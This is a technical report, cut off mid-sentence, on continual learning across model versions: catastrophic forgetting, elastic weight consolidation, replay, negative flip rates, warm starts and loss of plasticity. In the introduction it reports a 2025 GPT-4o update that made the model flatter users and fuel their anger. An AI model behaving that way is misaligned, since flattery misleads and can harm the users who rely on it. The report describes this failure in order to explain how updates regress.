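# Continual learning across successive model versions

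## What continual learning is and what changes between model versions

Continual learning means training a machine-learning system in stages, so that it keeps what it learned earlier and builds on it. Researchers also call it lifelong, incremental or sequential learning. Most of the research is on a single neural network that learns a series of tasks while its design stays the same. Commercial systems change often, and between releases the developers may collect new data, rewrite the training code or replace the underlying model. If the new release loses something the old one did well, the developers have to train for it again.

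Composer, the coding model in Cursor's programming editor, has gone through several of these changes in quick succession. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, version 1.5 used the same pretrained model as Composer 1 but took reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) 20 times further. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a switch to a new starting point for version 2. After internal tests, the company chose Kimi K2.5, a model of about a trillion parameters from the developer Moonshot, trained it further on a mixture of mostly code, and then applied reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that version 2.5 also started from Kimi K2.5 but used 25 times as many synthetic training tasks, while the company was already training a much larger model from scratch. Cursor also makes smaller updates much faster. *Improving Composer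 through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company uses users' reactions as a training signal and ships a new version as often as every five hours, after checking for regressions.

Each new version should keep the old one's programming skill and many of its small habits. While training Composer 2, Cursor penalised the model for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished, and watched for odd behaviour such as long chains of reasoning inside code comments. A base model from another company comes without this kind of training, so a developer who changes the base has to train such habits again. Cursor did carry over one training technique from Composer 1.5 to Composer 2, self-summarisation, in which the model condenses its work so far and continues from the summary.

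An update can weaken behaviour that a model should keep but that nobody has listed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a case in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which received five major updates in about a year, each with new training of its behaviour. The update of 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and fuel their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but no test before release tracked sycophancy.

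### The vocabulary of training

A *version* is one trained state of a system that developers release or build on, together with the code, data and settings that produced it. The *weights* are the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output. In a *training run*, a program feeds the network batches of examples and adjusts the weights slightly after each one to reduce the *loss*, a measure of error. A run can start from random weights, which is called *training from scratch*, or from the weights of an earlier run, which is called a *warm start*.

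Developers train large language models in two phases. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which produces a *base model*. A base model mostly continues text (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Static Models*) and is poor at following instructions or holding a conversation. *Post-training* then teaches it these skills and shapes its behaviour. At OpenAI, post-training consists of training on example answers written by people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning that makes highly rated responses more likely.

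An *adapter* is a small set of trained weights that developers add to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. The usual kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a system for personalised models on phones, adds an adapter of 17.4 million weights to a base model of 1.7 billion, and the adapter fits in 35 megabytes. A *weight difference* is a tuned model's weights minus the weights it started from, so an adapter is in effect a compressed weight difference.

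A *hyperparameter* is a setting that developers fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. *Hyperparameter optimisation* is the search for good values, usually by running many trials. The *search space* is the set of values the search may try. *Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Because only outputs pass between them, the two can have quite different designs.

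### Forgetting and the remedies for it

*Catastrophic forgetting* is a sharp decline in earlier skills caused by training on something new. The same weights serve every task, so when the loss covers only the new examples, training can change the weights in ways that ruin performance on the old tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, measured this on images of handwritten digits. They built 20 tasks of 1,000 images each, with a different fixed rotation for each task. A network trained on all the tasks' images shuffled together reached 89% accuracy. The same network trained on the tasks one after another, with five passes through each, ended at 43%.

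With a single pass per task, the sequential network did better, at 53%. The published averages imply that the five-pass network scored roughly 81% on each task right after finishing it, and the one-pass network only about 61%. More training taught the network each task better but erased more of the previous ones. This is the *stability-plasticity trade-off*, in which strengthening a network's ability to take in new knowledge (plasticity) tends to weaken its ability to hold on to old knowledge (stability), and vice versa.

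A network can also suffer *loss of plasticity*, a decline in its ability to learn new things after long or repeated training. This harms the next task rather than previous ones, so a method that completely prevents forgetting of old skills may still leave the network poor at learning new ones.

De Lange, Aljundi and colleagues (2019), in *A continual learning survey*, sort the remedies for forgetting into three families:

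- *Replay* mixes stored or generated examples of earlier data into later training.
- *Regularisation* adds a penalty to the loss that holds the network near its earlier state, as elastic weight consolidation does for the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks.
- *Separate parameters* give each task weights of its own, which later training leaves alone.

The third family can prevent forgetting entirely, but using a separate network for each task can lower accuracy because the networks cannot share what the tasks have in common. On the rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also trained 20 small networks, one per task, each with a twentieth of the hidden units. These networks forgot nothing but averaged only 67% accuracy, compared with 89% for a single network trained on all the data shuffled together.

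### Measuring what a new version keeps

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also supplied the field's standard bookkeeping. Suppose training runs through T stages, one task per stage. After each stage the researcher tests the network on every task, including those still to come, and writes the results into a table. The entry R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after stage i. Three measures follow:

- *Average accuracy* is the mean of the last row, R(T,1) to R(T,T).
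- *Backward transfer* is the mean of R(T,i) − R(i,i) over all tasks except the last. It compares accuracy at the end with accuracy just after the network learned the task, so a large negative value means catastrophic forgetting.
- *Forward transfer* is the mean of R(i−1,i) − b(i) over all tasks except the first, where b(i) is the accuracy of an untrained network with random weights. It measures how much earlier training helps on a task before the network has trained on it.

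An invented example with three tasks shows the arithmetic. Each task has ten possible answers, so an untrained network scores about 10%.

| Accuracy (%) | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 95 | 15 | 10 |
| After stage 2 | 80 | 80 | 25 |
| After stage 3 | 80 | 70 | 90 |

Average accuracy is (80 + 70 + 90) / 3 = 80%. Backward transfer is ((80 − 95) + (70 − 80)) / 2 = −12.5 points. Forward transfer is ((15 − 10) + (25 − 10)) / 2 = +10 points.

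Papers define these metrics differently, so their numbers may not be comparable. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of malware classification, defines forward transfer as the mean of all entries above the diagonal, without subtracting an untrained network's scores. On the table above, that gives 16.7, where the older formula gives 10. Its backward transfer averages the losses after every later stage, which gives −13.3, where the older formula gives −12.5. Neither version of forward transfer measures how fast the network learns a new task once training on it begins, which is often what a developer building the next release most wants to know. To measure that, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more often, so that each column of the table becomes a learning curve.

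All these measures are averages, so they can hide changes in individual answers. In the example, average accuracy over the tasks seen so far is 80% after both stage 2 and stage 3, and so is accuracy on task 1 alone. Suppose the test for task 1 has 100 images. Each version gets 20 of them wrong, but the table doesn't show whether they are the same 20. If the two sets of errors don't overlap, the newer version has fixed 20 answers and broken 20 others without changing the accuracy.

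A *negative flip* is a test item that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the *negative flip rate* as negative flips divided by all test items, which gives 20% in the example. Chen, Ni and colleagues divide by the items the old version got right, which gives 25%, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

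Real networks flip fewer answers than this worst case, but they do flip some. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, an image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3% on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, yet one was right and the other wrong on 10.4% of the images. Because the two copies were equally accurate, these disagreements split evenly, so replacing one copy with the other would produce about 5.2% negative flips. Moving from the early network AlexNet to the much better ResNet-152 removed a large share of the errors but still turned 3% of the answers from right to wrong.

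Language models show the same pattern with larger losses. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the old versions solved 43 to 125 of the problems compared, and the new version failed 10 to 17 of those in each update. These loss rates are rough because the sets are small and each model gave only one answer per problem.

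Sheng and Lu tested whether the lost answers were lucky guesses by measuring how well the old model's low confidence predicted which answers later flipped, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.84 on one set of multiple-choice questions, so many of those flips affected answers the old model was unsure of. They ranged from only 0.44 to 0.64 on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, so for code, at least, an update can break answers that the old version gave with confidence.

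### What changes and what developers can carry forward

Classical continual learning varies the data and the task and keeps the rest fixed. Yan and colleagues allow more to change between two versions, including the architecture, the training algorithm and the hyperparameters. For systems under development, six kinds of change matter:

- *Data*: the developers add newer examples, remove bad ones or change the mixture.
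- *Task*: the system has to do something it did not do before, or do the old thing to a different standard.
- *Architecture*: the number, type or size of the layers changes, or the vocabulary into which a language model divides text.
- *Base model*: the developers put their post-training on a different pretrained model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.
- *Training code*: someone fixes a bug, rewrites the loss or brings in a new algorithm.
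- *Search space*: a hyperparameter appears or disappears, or its permitted range moves.

A *developer adjustment* is a change that developers make to an algorithm, its code or its search space between two rounds of hyperparameter optimisation. Hyperparameter transfer reuses earlier search results after such an adjustment. It is the narrowest form of carrying knowledge between versions because it doesn't require keeping any model weights.

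| What developers carry | How the new version uses it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training continues from them (a warm start) | Layers of a different shape; loss of plasticity |
| Weight differences | Developers add the old tuning to a new base | Shapes must match, and the difference may suit only the old base |
| Behaviour | The new model trains on the old one's outputs (distillation) | The old model's mistakes can come along |
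| Data | Replay, or a complete retraining | Storage, privacy rules, compute |
| Tuning results | The next search starts from earlier findings | New code may favour different settings |

Yan and colleagues refine distillation to preserve the old model's behaviour without its mistakes. They add a term to the loss that pulls the new model's outputs towards the old model's, and give it extra weight on the training items that the old model got right. When they trained the same small ImageNet network twice, the second network had 6.44% negative flips without the extra term and 2.35% with it. The error rate rose only slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%.

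Developers can also carry over only the data and retrain from scratch on all of it. This avoids forgetting because old and new examples are shuffled together, so the model learns from both throughout training. This joint training produced the 89% on the rotated digits, and De Lange and colleagues treat it as the upper limit for methods that rehearse stored examples. It does not preserve individual answers, though. The two ResNet-152 networks were trained on identical data and still disagreed on a tenth of the images.

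Retraining from scratch is expensive. Developers must keep all the old data, which storage limits or privacy law may forbid, and pay for the whole computation each time. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) puts the training of GPT-4, a model now several generations old, at 25,000 graphics processors running for 100 days and about $100 million. It gives no source for these figures, so they only indicate the scale. Pretraining may no longer be the larger part of the cost. Cursor spent more compute on post-training Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining its base model, so a team that starts over must pay for both phases again.

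## Training one network on tasks in sequence: catastrophic forgetting and elastic weight consolidation

The first clear demonstrations of catastrophic forgetting came from researchers who used small neural networks as models of human memory. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on 17 "ones" addition facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 "twos" facts (2+1 to 2+9, and 1+2 to 9+2) and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by trial 15 the network got none right. In the first trials on the twos, accuracy fell even on 1+2 and 2+1, which belonged to both sets. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews this work and the decade of research that followed.

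McCloskey and Cohen then repeated a 1959 memory experiment, using a network in place of the human volunteers. The volunteers had learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it once they had mastered the second. The network lost almost the whole first list before it gave a single correct answer from the second. Changing the number of hidden units or the learning rate did not prevent this, and neither did extra practice on the first list. Yet the same network easily learned both lists when it was trained on them together. It had room for all the pairs, so the order of training must have caused the loss.

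Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in networks that studied items one after another and then had to recognise them. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items, and their ability to tell studied items from new ones often declined with further learning, when it should have improved. Ratcliff tried several variants, including one that started with some knowledge already in place, but none solved both problems.

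These tests may overstate how much a network loses. Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989) measured how long networks took to relearn the old material, and often found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything recovered very quickly. Later experiments found cases in which the loss was more severe. A developer deciding whether to retrain a lost skill would want both the test results and the relearning time.

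### Why new training overwrites old solutions

A network stores each fact across many weights, and each weight helps store many facts. This sharing lets the network generalise to new examples, but it also means that learning new facts can damage old ones.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, uses the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After training switches from task A to task B, the gradient reflects only the examples of B. Gradient descent therefore changes weights that A depends on if doing so lowers the error on B, and it does not correct the resulting damage to A.

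An invented network with a single weight, θ, shows this in numbers. Task A works best at θ = 0 and has an importance of 4, meaning that its loss rises steeply as the weight moves away from 0. Task B works best at θ = 1 and has an importance of 1:

- Loss on A = ½ × 4 × θ² = 2θ²
- Loss on B = ½ × 1 × (θ − 1)²

After training on A, the weight is 0, the loss on A is 0 and the loss on B is 0.5. Training on B with a learning rate of 0.5 then moves the weight to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and eventually 1. The loss on B falls to 0, while the loss on A rises to 0.5, 1.13, 1.53 and eventually 2.

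Real networks have many weights, and their losses are much less regular. French describes "weight cliffs", places where even a small change in the weights wrecks earlier learning. Many early remedies therefore tried to make different facts use different parts of the network, for example by allowing only a few hidden units to be active at a time. This reduced forgetting, but the networks became worse at generalising to new examples because different facts shared less of the network.

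### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind introduced *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). EWC still lets tasks share weights, but it slows learning on the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. The researchers expected this to work because many settings of a large network's weights perform a task equally well, so there is probably a good solution for task B close to the one already found for task A.

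While training on task B, EWC minimises this loss:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B. The sum runs over all weights, and θ*_A,i is the value of weight i at the end of task A. F_i is an estimate of how important weight i is to task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. The penalty acts like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, and the spring is stiffer for more important weights.

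In the one-weight example, F is 4 and the old value is 0. With λ = 1, the loss becomes ½(θ − 1)² + 2θ². Its slope is (θ − 1) + 4θ, which is zero at θ = 0.2.

| State of the weight | θ | Loss on A | Loss on B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After plain training on B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| After training on B with the penalty, λ = 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

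Here the penalty leads to the same point as training on both tasks together, which gives the lowest possible sum of the two losses. A stronger penalty would preserve more of the performance on A but allow less learning on B. With λ = 10, the weight would stop at about 0.02 and the loss on B would still be 0.48, barely below where it started.

A second weight shows why the importance values matter. Suppose task B's loss is also lowest when this weight is 1, again with an importance of 1, but task A doesn't depend on it. EWC gives the weight an importance of 0 for task A, so it moves to 1 and adds nothing to either loss. A uniform penalty that treated both weights as having an importance of 4 would hold both at 0.2, which would raise the loss on B from 0.32 to 0.64 with no benefit to A.

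EWC takes its importance values from the *Fisher information*. To calculate it for one weight, the program measures, on examples from task A, how strongly a small change in the weight would alter the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to an answer. It then squares the results and averages them. Without squaring, the increases and decreases would cancel out at the end of training, leaving an average close to zero even for an important weight. Near a minimum of the loss, the Fisher information equals the loss's curvature, which is the "importance" in the one-weight example. Calculating it requires only gradients, which a training program computes anyway, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of weights and examples.

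The justification for the penalty comes from Bayes' rule. Training can be seen as a search for the most probable weights given the data. If the data come in two independent parts, A and B, then:

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B)

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on B. The last term doesn't depend on the weights, so it doesn't affect which weights are best. The middle term, the probability of the weights after training on A, contains everything that task A's data revealed about the weights. A developer who had this term could discard A's data without losing any of that information.

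Nobody can calculate that term exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximate it with a bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's value at the end of task A and narrower where the Fisher information is larger. The logarithm of a bell curve is an upside-down parabola, and flipping its sign gives the penalty. The derivation implies λ = 1, but in practice researchers tune it. The approximation is reliable only near the old solution, and it treats every weight separately, so it ignores cases where a change in one weight could make up for a change in another.

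### Results on shuffled digits and Atari games

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on *permuted MNIST*, a series of tasks built from a standard set of handwritten digits. Each task shuffles the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. Shuffling doesn't make the digits harder to classify for a network that treats pixels as a plain list, but each shuffle needs a different solution. The network had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained on each task's data 20 times, without returning to earlier tasks.

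With plain training, the network forgot the first task as soon as training on the second began, and it forgot more with every further task. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but left too little freedom to learn the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned three tasks in turn and stayed accurate on all of them. In a longer series, the researchers compared EWC with dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off units during training, and tried 50 combinations of hyperparameters in each experiment. Earlier work with dropout had achieved reasonable results on at most two shuffles. EWC handled many more, with only a modest rise in the error rate.

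The Atari experiments were harder. Each used ten games, drawn at random from 19 that a standard game-playing network could learn to human level on its own. The agent played them in long blocks, in random order, and returned to some of them later. Each game was scored from 0 (no better than random play) to 1 (human level or above), for a maximum total of 10. With plain training the total stayed below 1, because the agent never retained more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several games, but scored lower in total than ten networks trained on one game each.

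The agent in this experiment combined EWC with the other two families of remedy. Its network had about four times as many weights as the standard one, plus a few small parameters for each game. It also kept recent experience of each game in memory and trained on it repeatedly. A separate component guessed which game was on the screen, and telling the agent the correct game improved its total score only modestly. The EWC penalty for a game took effect only after 20 million frames of play, so it preserved knowledge over the longest periods.

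To test whether the Fisher information identified the important weights, Kirkpatrick and colleagues also trained an agent on one game and added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the weights estimated to be unimportant did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the estimates were useful. But noise that should have had no effect, according to the estimates, did as much harm as the noise concentrated on unimportant weights. The researchers concluded that their method was too confident that some weights were unimportant, and considered this its main limitation.

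Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the basic finding on small problems in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, which reuses the original title. On shuffled and rotated digits, networks trained with EWC forgot much less than networks given plain training, but they learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

### Replay and separate parameters

Replay adds stored examples from old tasks to the training data, so the gradient again includes the error on those tasks. Researchers tried many ways of choosing the examples in the 1990s, and according to French, all of them reduced forgetting.

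When the old examples are no longer available, the old network can supply substitutes. Robins (1995) fed random inputs to a trained network and recorded its outputs. These input-output pairs, which he called pseudopatterns, approximate what the network has learned, and mixing them with new examples greatly reduces forgetting, though less than real examples do. *Deep generative replay* applies the idea to images. It trains a second network to produce images like those of earlier tasks, and a copy of the old classifier labels them. The image generator also learns in sequence, so it too needs replay to avoid forgetting.

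*Learning without Forgetting* takes less computation because it generates no images. A copy of the old network labels the new task's images with its probabilities for the old classes, and the new network trains to reproduce those probabilities, which is distillation from one version to the next.

van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, compared these methods on equal terms. For the replay methods that use generated images or relabelled new ones, they weighted the two parts of the loss by the number of tasks so far. On the fifth task, new data received a weight of one fifth and replayed data four fifths, so that each task counted equally.

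The smallest version of separate parameters gives each task its own output units on top of a shared network. *Context-dependent gating* goes further by switching off a random selection of hidden units for each task, so that different tasks mostly train different weights. At the extreme, each task has its own complete network, like the 20 small networks on the rotated digits. The challenge then, according to *Three types of incremental learning*, is to let the tasks help each other. All these methods need the task's identity to select the right parameters.

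EWC's penalty compares each weight with its own earlier value, so developers can't use it if the next version has a different architecture. They can still use a replay collection after such a change, because it contains only examples and answers, which a network of any size or design can train on.

### Classes that never appear together

By 2018, researchers had reported both excellent and very poor results for EWC. Van de Ven and Tolias traced much of the disagreement to differences in what the network had to do when tested after training. They distinguished three settings and applied them to the same data, the ten digits split into five pairs (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on), which the network learned one pair at a time.

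| Setting | Question at the test | Plain training in sequence | Training on all data so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | The pair is known. Which of its two digits is this? | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | The pair is unknown. Is this the first or second digit of its pair? | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 19.9% | 97.9% |

EWC scored 98.6% in the task-incremental setting, close to the ceiling, though plain training was already at 87.2%. In the domain-incremental setting it reached only 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. In the class-incremental setting, EWC and the other penalty methods failed completely. *A Methodology-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Incremental Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports a similar pattern for the online EWC variant, which scored 99.0%, 65.4% and 20.6% in the three settings.

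A network would score near 20% if it answered every question with one of the last two digits it had learned. The penalty cannot prevent this, because the network never learned to separate digits from different stages. The first stage's training data contain only 0s and 1s, so the Fisher information records which weights help to separate a 0 from a 1. The second stage's data contain only 2s and 3s. No stage includes an example that would teach the network to separate a 0 from a 2.

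Suppose that after the first stage, an image of a 0 gets a score of 5 for "0" and 1 for "1". In the second stage the right answer is always 2 or 3, so training can lower the loss by raising the scores for those two digits on every image. The penalty does not restrict the weights leading to the new output units, because they played no part in the first stage. The same image may now score 8 for "2" and still score 5 for "0" and 1 for "1". The network is then right if it only has to choose between 0 and 1, but it answers "2" when choosing among all ten digits, even though the penalty has preserved everything it was meant to protect.

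Replay supplies the missing comparisons by putting old and new digits in the same batch. In the domain-incremental setting, only replay methods scored above 90%, and van de Ven and Tolias concluded that the class-incremental setting seems to require replay. The kind of replay matters, though, because Learning without Forgetting also failed there. It replays relabelled pictures of the new digits, so its batches never contain a 0 next to a 2 either.

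*Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) compared penalties with the simplest form of replay, a store of old examples that took up the same amount of memory. Replay did much better than online EWC, especially in the class-incremental setting. A uniform penalty also outperformed online EWC, as did Adagrad, a general-purpose training algorithm that takes smaller steps on weights with a history of large gradients. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, by contrast, found that a uniform penalty blocked new learning. Different tasks and tuning may explain the conflict, but it weakens the case that EWC works because of its importance values.

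One reasonable answer to the main objection is that many systems do know which task they face, just as someone learning several musical instruments can tell which one they are holding. Under that condition, penalties perform nearly as well as training on all tasks together. Where the task is unknown, a developer can add a component to identify it, as in the Atari agent. This is easier with video games, which look quite different from one another, than with handwritten digits. In a class-incremental problem, identifying the task is most of the difficulty, so adding this component moves the problem there.

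A stronger reply is that the old data may be gone or too bulky to keep. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that a store of examples must grow with the number of tasks, which would make it impractical for a long series. EWC needs no old examples and can merge the penalties for several tasks into one, so the memory it uses need not grow. The 2025 replication is less relevant to the objection because each of its tasks contained all ten digits.

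### What developers of large models use

The 2026 systems described in the introduction rely on data and separate parameters. Heirloom's personal adapters are separate parameters, while Cursor relied on a much larger set of training tasks for Composer 2.5. Developers seldom publish enough training code to rule out a penalty like the one in elastic weight consolidation, but no large model described in this report depends on one.

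A developer who still has task A's data often doesn't need a penalty. In the Bayesian derivation, the middle term stands in for those data when they are no longer available. With even a small random sample of the data, the developer can estimate the loss on A directly at any weights, whereas the penalty approximates it with a parabola that is accurate only near the old weights.

Keeping old training data also usually takes less space than EWC's penalty. EWC stores two extra numbers for every weight, its old value and its importance. The network that van de Ven and Tolias used on the split digits had about 480,000 weights, so at four bytes per number the penalty takes up 3.8 megabytes. The same space would hold almost 4,900 of the training images, while iCaRL, one of the replay methods in their comparison, kept only 2,000. For a model of a trillion weights like Kimi K2.5, the extra numbers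 would take up four terabytes even at two bytes each, enough for more than 600 billion words of plain English. They would also all have to be available at every update, whereas training reads text a batch at a time.

Large models may also need less protection of any kind against forgetting, because they start from broad pretraining. McRae and Hetherington (1993) pretrained a small network on a random sample from a highly structured domain, and it showed no catastrophic forgetting in later learning. New examples from such a domain resemble ones the network has already learned, so learning them changes the network less. Language has much of this structure, but language models can still lose skills when developers later train them on new facts.

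Penalties make the most sense for a developer who has a model's weights but not its training data, as is usual for a company building on someone else's open model. Even then, the developer can instead have a language model generate its own replay examples, as Robins's network did with random inputs, and train the next model on them, even if the two models share no weights.

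## Retraining as the data grow: warm starts and lost plasticity

A developer who trains on old and new data together avoids most forgetting, but still has to choose the starting weights for each new run. A network that starts from the previous version's weights, known as a warm start, often ends up less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same data, even though most of the data have not changed and the old weights should therefore be a good starting point.

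### The warm-start gap

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested warm starts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They randomly split the training images into two halves and trained one ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on the first half until it stopped improving, then on both halves together. Another ResNet-18 trained on both halves from random weights. They repeated this with a simpler three-layer network and with logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. They also compared SGD, which is gradient descent on small batches, with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight.

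| Accuracy on unseen images (%) | First half only | Warm start, then all data | Random start, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.2 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 70.5 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 36.0 | 36.1 | 39.4 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 37.9 | 39.6 | 40.5 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 31.8 | 33.3 | 33.8 |

Ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the gap, because the first half of the images stayed in the training set throughout and the warm-started ResNet improved in the second phase. With Adam, the new images raised test accuracy by 7.5 points for a ResNet trained from scratch but only 3.9 points for the warm-started one. The warm-started three-layer network gained almost nothing from them. Both ResNets learned to classify the training images perfectly, so the gap doesn't show up in training accuracy.

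Logistic regression lost less than a point of accuracy when warm-started. Its loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so training heads for the same lowest point wherever it starts. A network with hidden layers has many equally good solutions, and the starting weights affect which one it finds. Ash and Adams suggest that the first round of training may rule out the solutions that would explain the data most naturally, but they did not show this.

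The gap depended on the data. With Adam, the ResNet lost 6.4 points on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes, but only 0.1 on photographs of house numbers. A few passes through half the images were enough to cause a gap, so stopping the first phase early did not help. When Ash and Adams added the images 1,000 at a time and trained the network fully after each addition, the gap widened as the data accumulated.

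To try to close the gap, they then tested every combination of four batch sizes and three learning rates in each phase. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones, but their second phase alone took about as long as training from scratch. Their final weights also correlated little with the weights from the first phase. These settings apparently worked by moving the network so far that it lost most of what it had learned in the first phase. Penalties on large weights raised accuracy for both kinds of network but did not close the gap between them.

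### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams proposed changing the old weights slightly before each new round of training. Their method, *shrink and perturb*, sets each weight as follows:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + small random noise

The shrinkage factor λ lies between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 1 and adding no noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting it to 0 leaves only the noise, which is a random start.

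Shrinking the weights barely changes the network's answers. Most of the networks in these experiments use ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying such a unit's input by 0.6 therefore multiplies its output by 0.6. In a three-layer network, multiplying the weights in every layer by 0.6 multiplies every final score by 0.6³, or 0.216. The highest score is still the highest, so the network gives the same answer with less confidence. For example, if an image's scores are 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 98%. After shrinking, the scores are 1.08 and 0.22, and the probability is 70%.

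This argument holds exactly only for a network without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input) or batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's values). In practice, predictions are also robust to shrinking in networks that have them. A three-layer network with bias terms lost accuracy only when λ fell below 0.6, and a ResNet only under extreme shrinking.

The lost confidence helps by balancing the gradients from old and new images. A trained network already fits the old images, so their gradients are very small, and the large gradients from the new images dominate the early steps of training. In the example, shrinking raises the loss on an old image from 0.02 to 0.35, so the old images influence training again, even though the network still classifies them correctly.

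Noise alone can also rebalance the gradients, but it damages what the network has learned. In one comparison, a plain warm start reached 50.8% accuracy in 13.6 minutes, and a random start reached 55.2% in 34 minutes. Adding enough noise to raise the warm start's accuracy to 54.4% increased its training time to 165 minutes.

Shrinking the weights as well as adding noise kept part of the time saved by a warm start. In the experiment where images arrived 1,000 at a time, λ = 0.6 with a little noise matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch each time, and training was much faster. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than retraining from scratch, but training took longer as λ fell because the network started further from its old solution. Shrink and perturb saves computation but not storage, because the network still trains on the whole data set in every round.

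### Losing the ability to learn over many stages

A product may go through dozens of updates, and the damage can build up. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet through 20 rounds of growing data. It started with five of the classes in CIFAR-100 and received five more in each round, while still training on the old ones. Unlike Ash and Adams, they used learning-rate schedules and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). After each round, they compared the network with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The warm-started network was more accurate at first, but its accuracy relative to the other network began to fall after 40 classes, and with all 100 it was 5% lower.

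In that experiment the problem gets harder as classes arrive, but Dohare and colleagues also built *Continual ImageNet*, a long series of separate tasks of similar difficulty. Each task is to distinguish two kinds of object, using 600 training images of each, and the network trains on them for 250 passes before the next pair arrives. Networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and at some learning rates they did worse. The tests never included old tasks, so forgetting cannot explain the decline.

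Reinforcement learning can cause loss of plasticity even when the task stays fixed, because the agent's data change as its behaviour changes. In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Loss of plasticity is therefore one possible reason for plateaus in long training runs, such as that of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2.

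Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside networks that lost plasticity:

- *Inactive units.* A ReLU unit that outputs zero for every example receives a gradient of zero, so its incoming weights stop changing. In a long series of shuffled-digit tasks, up to 25% of the units had died after 800 tasks. An article from Amii, the Alberta institute behind the research, puts the possible share at 90% over longer periods.
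- *Growing weights.* The average size of the weights rose steadily. Large weights tend to make the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent.
- *Less varied units.* More and more units in a layer computed nearly the same thing, so the network had fewer distinct features available for the next task.

These changes do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Networks trained with dropout looked similar to ordinary networks on all three measures but lost more plasticity. Adam, which trained the more accurate ResNets in the warm-start experiment, made the loss of plasticity much worse on the shuffled digits.

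The researchers' remedy, *continual backpropagation*, adds a small repair step to ordinary training:

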